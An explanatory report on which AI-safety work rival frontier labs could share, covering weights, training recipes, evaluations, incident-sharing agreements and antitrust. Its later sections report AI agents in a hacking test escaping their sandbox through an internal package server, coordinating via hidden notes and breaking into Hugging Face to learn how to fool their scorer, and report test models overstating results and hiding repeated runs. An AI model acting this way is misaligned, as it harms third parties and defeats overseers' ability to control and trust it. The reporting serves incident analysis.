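# Which frontier AI work rival labs could pool without merging

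## What would it mean for rival AI labs to pool work without merging?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the usual examples. These firms compete for customers, staff and chips, but they share many problems. People try to talk their models into helping with crimes, intruders target their files, and models sometimes do things their makers never intended. A lab that works on these problems alone may spend months finding a flaw that a competitor has already found.

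Pooling means sharing some work or resources while each firm stays separately owned and keeps competing. The main candidates are information about things that went wrong, security practices, equipment for testing models, safety research and computing power. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) gives the usual argument for pooling, which is that firms under heavy commercial pressure may let safety slip, and joint work could raise the standard for all of them. Felstead also gives a usual worry, that competition authorities may object to rivals working together. A simpler worry is that a partner will gain the means to build a better product.

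### From raw data to a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean their data. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model makes a mistake, the training software adjusts the model weights, which are the numbers that set the strength of connections inside its network. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers, and alternate this with testing until the model meets their specification. After that, they build a system around the model (ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is a model inside it), release it, and keep monitoring and updating it. By the report's estimate, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

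The firms most closely guard their models' weights and training recipes. Anyone with the weights can run the model and alter it. The training recipe is the data, methods, settings and know-how that produced those weights. A developer can give away the weights and keep the recipe. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the part that cuts text into units), a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. These would not let an outsider repeat the training.

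Outsiders normally have only black-box access to a closed model, meaning they can send queries and read the answers. White-box access means being able to inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Even with black-box access, outsiders can train another model on the closed model's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities, which is called distillation. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation is "adversarial" when it violates the owner's terms.

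Compute is the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run a model, often measured in chip-hours. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Interpretability research examines a model's internal computations to try to explain its behaviour. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits, and a near miss is one that stopped short of harm. The candidates for sharing fit into the chain roughly as follows.

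| Stage | What the lab does | What rivals might share here |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and curation | Gathers, cleans and filters examples | Research on filtering out dangerous material |
| Pre-training | Turns data and compute into a base model | Computing power; security practices for weights and data centres |
| Post-training | Refines behaviour, with repeated testing | Evaluation infrastructure; safety and interpretability research |
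| System integration | Adds filters, tools and an interface | Research on safeguards |
| Deployment and release | Opens the system to staff, customers or the public | Evaluations before release; defences against distillation |
| Monitoring and updates | Watches use and repairs faults | Reports of incidents and near misses |

The last row oversimplifies, because models can also cause trouble before release. The US standards agency NIST has issued practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. These incidents complicate sharing because explaining why a model went wrong in training may require describing the training, while a report of what a model did to a customer need not reveal the recipe.

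### What pooling is, and what it is not

In a merger, two firms come under one owner and stop competing. Firms that pool work keep separate owners, staff and products. A licence is narrower than a pool, because one firm owns something and lets another use it on stated terms, usually for money. A supply contract is a purchase, so a lab that rents chips from a competitor is its customer. Some developers already do their pre-training on chips owned by specialised providers. To pool compute, rivals would have to contribute chips or money to a shared supply and agree on who may use it and for what.

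An agreement to slow down is harder to distinguish from a pool. Felstead counts a "developmental pause", in which labs agree to stop work if a model crosses some safety threshold, as a form of collaboration, alongside joint testing, incident sharing and shared compute. But a pool gives members something extra to work with and leaves them free to build and sell as they please, while a pause restricts what they build or sell. US courts are most suspicious of that kind of deal between competitors. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-minded project comes close to artificial general intelligence (systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does, the company will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Ceasing to compete would be a slow-down, and the assistance might well be a pool, depending on terms that nobody has written.

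Labs can also cooperate more loosely, without pooling work. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) distinguish coordination, where parties pursue common goals independently and in parallel, from collaboration, where they pursue them jointly. Six labs that each publish their own safety policy have coordinated, but they would be pooling work if they wrote one test suite together and all ran it.

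The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry non-profit, founded in 2023, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; their fees fund it and their representatives sit on its board, according to its *Our mission*. *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement, in place since March 2025, under which the members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

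The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, using the vocabulary of a presidential order that Leong (2026) reported in September 2026 in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. Technology executives also signed a voluntary framework for self-regulation that month. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, tests leading models before and after release.

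Two labs that give their models to the same tester share its skill and equipment without having to show each other anything, though neither government body is a pool.

### Rival and non-rival goods

Economists call a good rival when one party's use of it leaves less for others. Chip time is rival because when Anthropic uses a chip for an hour, OpenAI cannot have that hour. A warning is non-rival. A lab that tells five competitors about a trick for getting round safety filters still knows the trick itself, and the fifth competitor learns as much as the first. Economists call a non-rival good a club good when its members can exclude outsiders, as in a members-only exchange of warnings. A few goods even become more valuable as more labs use them, such as a common format for test results.

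Labs can't safely share everything that is non-rival and negotiate only over chips. Model weights and training recipes are non-rival, since copying them leaves the original intact, but the owner loses its lead over firms that lacked them. Whether a good is rival therefore determines how hard it is to divide, but not whether its owner can share it without losing too much.

Some items fall between rival and non-rival goods. Any number of labs can run the same set of test questions, but if the questions get into a model's training data, its scores will be too high. Bucknall and colleagues discuss this problem under the reliability of evaluations. Each new holder of the questions makes such a leak more likely. The engineers who read warnings and act on them are also a rival good, even when the warnings are not.

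### Five tests for a shared item

Five questions sort the candidates.

1. Does one firm's use reduce another's? If so, the partners need a rule for dividing the thing and somebody has to pay for more of it. If not, they mainly have to decide who may see it.
2. What does the item reveal about weights or recipe? Handing over the weights file is the extreme case. A detailed account of a fault can give away a training method almost by accident.
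3. Does it raise rivals' capabilities as well as their safety? Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to steer a model, is a standard example of a safety technique that also improved performance.
4. Can the recipient check that it is true and complete? A competitor has reasons to leave out the embarrassing half of a report, and a firm that relies on a false all-clear may be worse off than one that received nothing.
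5. What legal exposure does it create? Competition law is the largest part of this, though a report may also contain customers' data or hand evidence to someone who wants to sue.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* credits the legal and technical arrangements for its exchange with protecting intellectual property and ensuring antitrust compliance. But the more a lab removes from a report to keep its methods secret, the less information the recipient has for checking it.

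### What the study of rival states found

Bucknall and colleagues made the closest existing attempt at this kind of sorting, but for states, chiefly the United States and China. They considered four ways joint work on technical safety could go wrong. It could advance the world's most capable AI, including its dangerous capabilities. It could help a lagging rival catch up. It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. And it could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software.

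They then rated four areas of work against these risks.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
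| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means confirming an existing claim, such as how much compute a training run used. It scores well because the parties can agree in advance on what an inspector will learn. The paper compares it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a set resolution. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They score best because they mostly codify what everyone already knows.

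Infrastructure covers shared computing clusters and research software. It serves many purposes, so a partner could divert chips meant for safety experiments to other work. Evaluations carry a subtler risk because a good test of dangerous abilities has to draw out the best a model can do, and the techniques for doing so can be useful outside testing. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" markedly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products. Tests of biological or cyber abilities also contain specialist knowledge that a state would rather not share.

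The authors conclude that verification and protocols are the less challenging areas, but add that states need not avoid the other two. The ratings are judgements based on the nature of the work and on precedent; the authors did not count leaks or measure what any partner gained. They also left out the benefits of cooperation, so an area they rate as low-risk may offer little benefit. That could easily be true of a standard that only codifies common knowledge.

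Their areas are also broad, and the risk varies a good deal within each. Software for running tests, such as UK AISI's *Inspect*, exposes very little, while a method for drawing out a model's knowledge of pathogens exposes a lot. An incident standard is only a blank form, and the completed reports, which a lab would want from its rivals, get no rating. Interpretability research isn't rated either.

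One of their historical cases closely fits the question about weights and recipes. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. A safety measure is a good candidate for sharing if it can be separated from the thing it protects. Much AI safety work is harder to separate because it consists of changes to how a lab trains its model.

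### When the rivals are companies in one country

The four risks carry different weight when the rivals are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rather than hostile states. Sabotage is less of a concern because a company that planted a backdoor in a partner's systems would have to answer for it in a court that both recognise. The two can also sign contracts with audits and damages, which such states mostly cannot enforce on each other. National secrets matter less as well, at least between the firms. When a test involves hazardous knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, a government body such as CAISI can act as an intermediary.

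The risk of helping a rival catch up is probably greater between labs than between states. States also worry about losing a lead, but labs sell similar products to the same customers, so a small improvement in training or in drawing out a model's abilities could show up in a competitor's next release. The labs' sensitive information is mostly commercial, and the weights and the training recipe are the core of it.

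No competition authority polices an agreement between Washington and Beijing, but agreements between two American companies fall under the Sherman Act, an antitrust law that forbids agreements in restraint of trade and that both the government and private parties can enforce. Felstead thinks that most safety collaboration, including joint testing and incident reports, would probably survive a challenge, but that an agreement to pause carries considerable risk. He also thinks the uncertainty itself causes much of the harm, since a lab's lawyers may advise against a project that a court would have allowed. He therefore proposes, among other things, an antitrust safe harbour, a legal rule that protects specified cooperation between competitors from competition-law claims.

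The FMF's six members are all from one country. They don't include Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose open-weight models CAISI has assessed from the outside. A pool that included those developers would face both the state-level and the commercial risks.

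## Why do model weights and training recipes stay out of any pool?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings, but they keep their model weights and training recipes to themselves, for different reasons. Weights are a finished product in one set of files, so anyone who copies them gets nearly everything the owner paid for. A recipe is a looser mixture of data, software and experience, which a competitor would mainly use to build its own next model. Part of the secrecy follows from the nature of these assets, and the rest is a business decision that labs have sometimes reversed.

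### The price of a weights file

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Vellum's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three to four months. Running 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days takes 216 to 288 million chip-hours, which would cost about $430 million to $580 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The true cost could be well above or below this, since the price is a guess and the chips may not all have run the whole time. The estimate also excludes salaries, data and failed experiments. Still, it is consistent with the "hundreds of millions" that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for developing a leading system.

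Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Labs don't publish the size of their closed models, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A thief would still need chips to run it, though far fewer than the owner needed to train it.

The copy also carries the whole capability. A customer with black-box access pays by the query: OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens of input to Astra and $50 per million of output, as Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, reports. If the customer misbehaves, OpenAI can close the account. Someone who holds the weights pays only for chips and electricity, can train the safeguards away, and has no account to close. (Distillation through such an account captures only some of the model's abilities, and the copyist has to pay for the queries.)

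A lab also can't take back its weights once they leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files for public download, and people had soon made more copies than Meta could trace. A lab that finds a fault in a model it serves can fix it for every customer overnight, but it can't fix the copies on strangers' machines.

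The advantage from stolen weights does shrink with time. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scores about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter. Someone who stole a closed model mainly for its hacking ability would gain perhaps half a year over someone who waited for a comparable open-weight model. Half a year is a long time in this industry, and the gap may be different for other abilities.

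### More holders, more risk

Suppose each organisation with a copy of the file has a chance *p* of losing it to a thief in a given year, independently of the others. Each holder keeps the file safe with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* holders keep it safe with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A thief needs only one copy, so the chance that the file is stolen that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the results are as follows.

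| Holders | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 23% |
| Four | 19% | 64% |

A full swap would be worse than the table suggests. If four labs each keep only their own model, an average of 0.2 models a year are stolen from the group. If each lab holds all four, any successful theft exposes all four, and the average rises to about 0.74.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Labs buy from the same chip makers and cloud companies and run much of the same software, so one newly discovered flaw might let an intruder into several of them. If all four holders always lost the file together, the yearly chance of a leak would stay at 5%, as with one holder. If no two ever lost it in the same year, the chance would be 20%. The formula's 18.5% (before rounding) is therefore close to the worst case for four holders who each face a 5% risk.

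The bigger problem is that *p* varies between holders, and a thief can pick the one with the weakest security. If three holders each have a 2% chance of losing the file and the fourth has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one loses it is about 25%, and most of that comes from the fourth. A store of several labs' best models would also attract more determined thieves than any one lab does now, which would raise *p* for everybody. Extra holders have caused leaks before. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model, as Mistral's chief executive confirmed.

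### What a recipe contains

Model weights are contained in a single file, but a training recipe is spread across a company's files and its employees' memories. The division below is approximate, and labs differ in how much of the recipe they write down.

| Part | What it includes | What the lab has in files | What its staff know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | The text, code and images in the training set, their proportions, and the filters | The data, the filtering software and the proportions | Why those proportions won out over others |
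| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Problems for the model to attempt, with a way of grading each attempt | The tasks and the grading software | Which tasks teach something useful and which ones a model can cheat on |
| Settings | The model's architecture, the size of each training step, the length of the run | Nearly all of it | When to depart from the settings |
| Infrastructure know-how | Ways to keep many thousands of chips busy and recover from faults | Software, logs and manuals | How to diagnose a run that is going wrong |
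| Research judgement | Experience of what failed, and of which small experiments to trust at full scale | Some experiment reports | Most of it |

A thief or a willing partner could transfer the files quickly, but staff knowledge spreads more slowly, usually when someone explains it or changes jobs.

Labs are giving more of this work to their own models. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely worded prompt. OpenAI also told the site that its researchers use Sol to debug training systems and run experiments. This work leaves behind prompts, logs and software, so some knowledge that employees once held only in their heads is now stored on a server, where an intruder can copy it.

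### How much a good recipe saves

Patel and Han (2026) measured two of these parts in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public training dataset to represent the state of open knowledge. They then trained models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new data or the reverse, and compared their scores on fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better model designs and settings reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

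If a recipe makes training *k* times more efficient, it saves a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of the compute bill. A lab planning a $500 million run could save $250 million by acquiring a recipe twice as efficient as its own, though it would more probably spend the same money and get a better model. The gains that Patel and Han measured accumulated over six years, so they don't measure one lab's lead over another, but they suggest that data is the more valuable part to steal. Work on data is also unglamorous. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) gives working out how much code to put in the training mix as an example of the "fairly boring work" that may still produce gains.

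Patel and Han's largest runs used about 10^19 calculations, which is tiny by current standards, and results at that size may not hold at the frontier. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many training methods give little or no benefit in small runs and a growing benefit in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by four in a run 100,000 times larger. If he is right, a frontier recipe is worth most to companies with enough chips to train at the same scale, which includes every other member of a pool of frontier labs.

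A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), gives indirect evidence of how long such a lead lasts. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it began using the same training method later, whereas many people credit AI assistance with its own research. If nostalgebraist is right, this recipe gave OpenAI a lead of roughly a year, though the data are sparse and can't show whether Anthropic learned the method from others or worked it out for itself.

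### Can a rival rebuild a method without the recipe?

Epoch AI tested something close to this in October 2026, with AI models in place of the rival (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique that has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Neither had seen the recent SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 chip-hours for experiments and no internet access.

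Sol at first appeared to reach 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the method. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model reported that it had. Both models had repeated near-identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out.

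The follow-up tests are more relevant to sharing. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, appeared to have memorised details of the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest of all with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these models matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

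So a written method may be worth less to its recipient than its author fears, because the recipient also needs the skill to make it work. But Epoch tested only one technique, and the recipients were AI models working alone. Experienced engineers at a rival lab would surely do better with the same paper, and they could call its authors. SDPO's inventors had also published it, so at least some methods that are hard to rediscover are available to anyone who reads the literature.

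### What OpenAI's loss record gave away

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training, and frontier labs normally keep their figures private. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt a common measure of progress as a basis for shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the need for such standards more urgent.

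Raschka explains the measure. The tester shows the model a passage and notes the probability it gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The log-perplexity of a passage with *N* tokens is then

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

and a lower number means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In terms of the typical probability given to the correct token, those scores correspond to about 37%, 40% and 47%.

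The evaluation organisation METR then estimated how fast log-perplexity was falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. An improvement of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

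The cause of the break is disputed, which shows how little of the recipe OpenAI released. gw argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed this and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits that account. He also relays a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Broader capability indices don't show this break. To explain the gap, METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

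Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI published its scores but not how it achieved them. Its chart has no figures for training compute, which Raschka says he would have liked to see. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so a competitor without that text can't score its own models on it. The loss record also covers only pretraining. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still improve about half as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole. If closed models behave similarly, the loss record misses about half of what a rival would want to know.

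Anthropic's conduct that autumn shows that the boundary can move. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, with unusually deep access to the company's information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. A month later, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), writing that labs rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind" to OpenAI. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes suspects that equivalent figures were among the November redactions, though he had no inside information. If he is right, Anthropic published the kind of figures it had withheld a month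 earlier, once OpenAI had gone first.

### Cases where labs have let go

Several common practices look at first like proof that weights and recipes can be shared after all.

One apparent exception is cloud hosting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement offers the model through Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS Bedrock as well as OpenAI's own service. Microsoft and Amazon both develop models themselves. A data centre has to load a model's weights onto chips to run it, so a lab that uses a rival's cloud accepts having its most valuable file on the rival's machines. The lab can accept this because the rival's role is narrow. The cloud company earns money from each query, and a contract can forbid it to study the model or train on it. Encryption and access controls can keep its employees from making a usable copy. It would also lose a great deal of business if customers came to believe that it stole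 from them. The location of the weights therefore matters less than who can copy them and for what purpose.

Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, under terms the two companies announced in October 2025. But Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI's business, so it would bear part of any damage it did to OpenAI. Members of a pool would have no such stake in one another, and giving them one would begin to look like a merger.

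Open-weight releases are stronger evidence, since anyone can download the model and the lab can't take it back. Meta released its later Llama models this way, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. A company may do this to attract developers or undercut a competitor that charges. It can choose a model that is no longer its best and test it for dangerous abilities first. These releases show that labs will give up weights when they expect to gain from it, but not that they would hand a competitor the model their current revenue depends on.

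Some Chinese labs also publish parts of their recipes. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 explained the reinforcement-learning method in enough detail for others to imitate, and the company released the weights but not the training data. The polemical essay *OpenAI Is Losing & Will Continue to Lose* contrasts DeepSeek's papers on efficient training with OpenAI's habit of publishing benchmark results without methods. A company that is behind has more reason to publish, because publishing attracts staff and attention and the company has less of a lead to lose. Still, DeepSeek has continued to compete after publishing its methods, which suggests that disclosure isn't always ruinous.

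Parts of a recipe also spread when researchers change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers have moved among the leading labs ever since. California, where several of these labs have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids departing researchers to take files and can forbid them to use specific confidential methods. They leave the data, graded tasks and software behind, but they remember which experiments failed and have a general sense of what works. Labs therefore already share some of this knowledge, without having agreed to it or being able to choose who receives it.

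### What labs cannot share and what they choose not to

A usable copy of a current frontier model is the clearest example of something labs can't pool. The recipient would get the whole product at once, and every extra holder would add to the risk of theft. After a theft, a court might compensate the owner with damages, but it couldn't restore the secret or retrieve the file from a criminal or a foreign government. A lab can still let others use or inspect the model on machines it controls, or release an older model if it is content for anyone to have it.

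Some of the training recipe is engineers' judgement, which a lab couldn't send to a rival, though it could lend the engineers. Other parts may belong to someone else. A lab that has paid to train on a newspaper's archive may have no right to pass the articles on, and customer data raises privacy as well as ownership problems.

Labs withhold most of the rest by choice, including their data proportions, their settings and the tasks they use for reinforcement learning. This is often sensible, because a better data mixture would help a rival's next product as much as the owner's, and Davidson's argument suggests that other frontier labs would benefit most. But a lab can release one written part of a recipe without the others, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their loss curves. A lab could also share its method for filtering dangerous biology out of training data and keep the proportions of the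 remaining data private.

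## Can labs share reports of incidents, near misses and weaknesses?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum already share warnings under their agreement of March 2025. It is voluntary, and its three categories have the following meanings, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules.
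- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission, including signs of who is responsible.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

Only member firms receive the information. The Forum had first tried this kind of sharing with published work. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

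The agreement also limits how recipients may use a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including evaluations, safeguards and safety research. A lab that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks may train its model to resist them, but may not use it to improve its product in other ways. A breach would be hard to spot, since rivals can't see what goes into a lab's training runs.

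Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used these exchanges to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. By April, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also sharing signs of distillation through the Forum, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

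Outsiders can check very little of this. The Frontier Model Forum has published three accounts of the exchange, but none gives a count of reports or an example of a flaw that one member fixed because another had found it. Outsiders can't tell whether every member contributes, or whether firms hold back their more embarrassing discoveries. Some secrecy is sensible, because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of reports each quarter and the typical time to a fix without giving attackers anything useful.

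### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and is meant to help companies learn before something goes wrong. In incident reporting, a company notifies a government body after a defined event, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing and recovering from an incident, done mostly by the company's own staff.

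The distinction matters most for near misses. The Forum wants to limit formal reporting to events above a clear threshold and to send lesser events and early warnings through voluntary channels. It also warns against rules under which telling other labs about a problem would trigger a duty to tell a regulator, because companies would then share less. The Forum's members fund it and would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in narrow rules. Its argument is still plausible, because a lab's lawyers will want to review every message to a rival if any of them might lead to a regulatory filing.

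A voluntary channel also works only if a lab recognises that it has something to share, which took OpenAI weeks in the summer of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions with software tools. OpenAI kept each agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without direct internet access, but the agents could still install software packages through OpenAI's internal copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program. They used Artifactory to leave messages for one another and eventually to reach the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

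| Date in 2026 | Event | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes in Artifactory, then reach the internet through it | Around 26 May, an OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | Responders trace the alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
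| 4–7 July | Agents' activity crashes Artifactory | Responders find that agents had gained administrator access, rebuild the system and tell JFrog about the flaw; cyber tests resume |
| 8–13 July | Agents find another way out and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know about the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | It knows that AI agents did it, but not whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI wants to know whether its own data is affected |
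| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | Other labs and the public can now act on it |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July its incident response leaders didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

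Accounts of the discovery differ. In its post of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that, according to Reuters's sources, the company was unaware of it until Hugging Face went public. OpenAI's later chronology partly supports both accounts. An internal alert started the investigation, but it came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems.

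The companies made the connection by comparing technical traces. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. A frontier lab might have recognised that name days earlier if Hugging Face had known whom to ask. Hugging Face isn't a member of the Forum, so the agreement didn't cover it. The labs could set up a shared contact point for outside victims without revealing anything about how they train their models.

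Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also describes a weakness in other companies' safeguards. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked their requests. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. Labs could usefully share cases like this too, since each lab has to decide how to let defenders through.

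### What the outside investigation added

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible to solve, though ExploitGym's designers hadn't intended them to be.

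The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. In its July post, OpenAI described models breaking in to obtain test solutions. METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they mainly sought information about how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. This finding is useful to other labs because moving the answer keys somewhere safer wouldn't have removed the motive.

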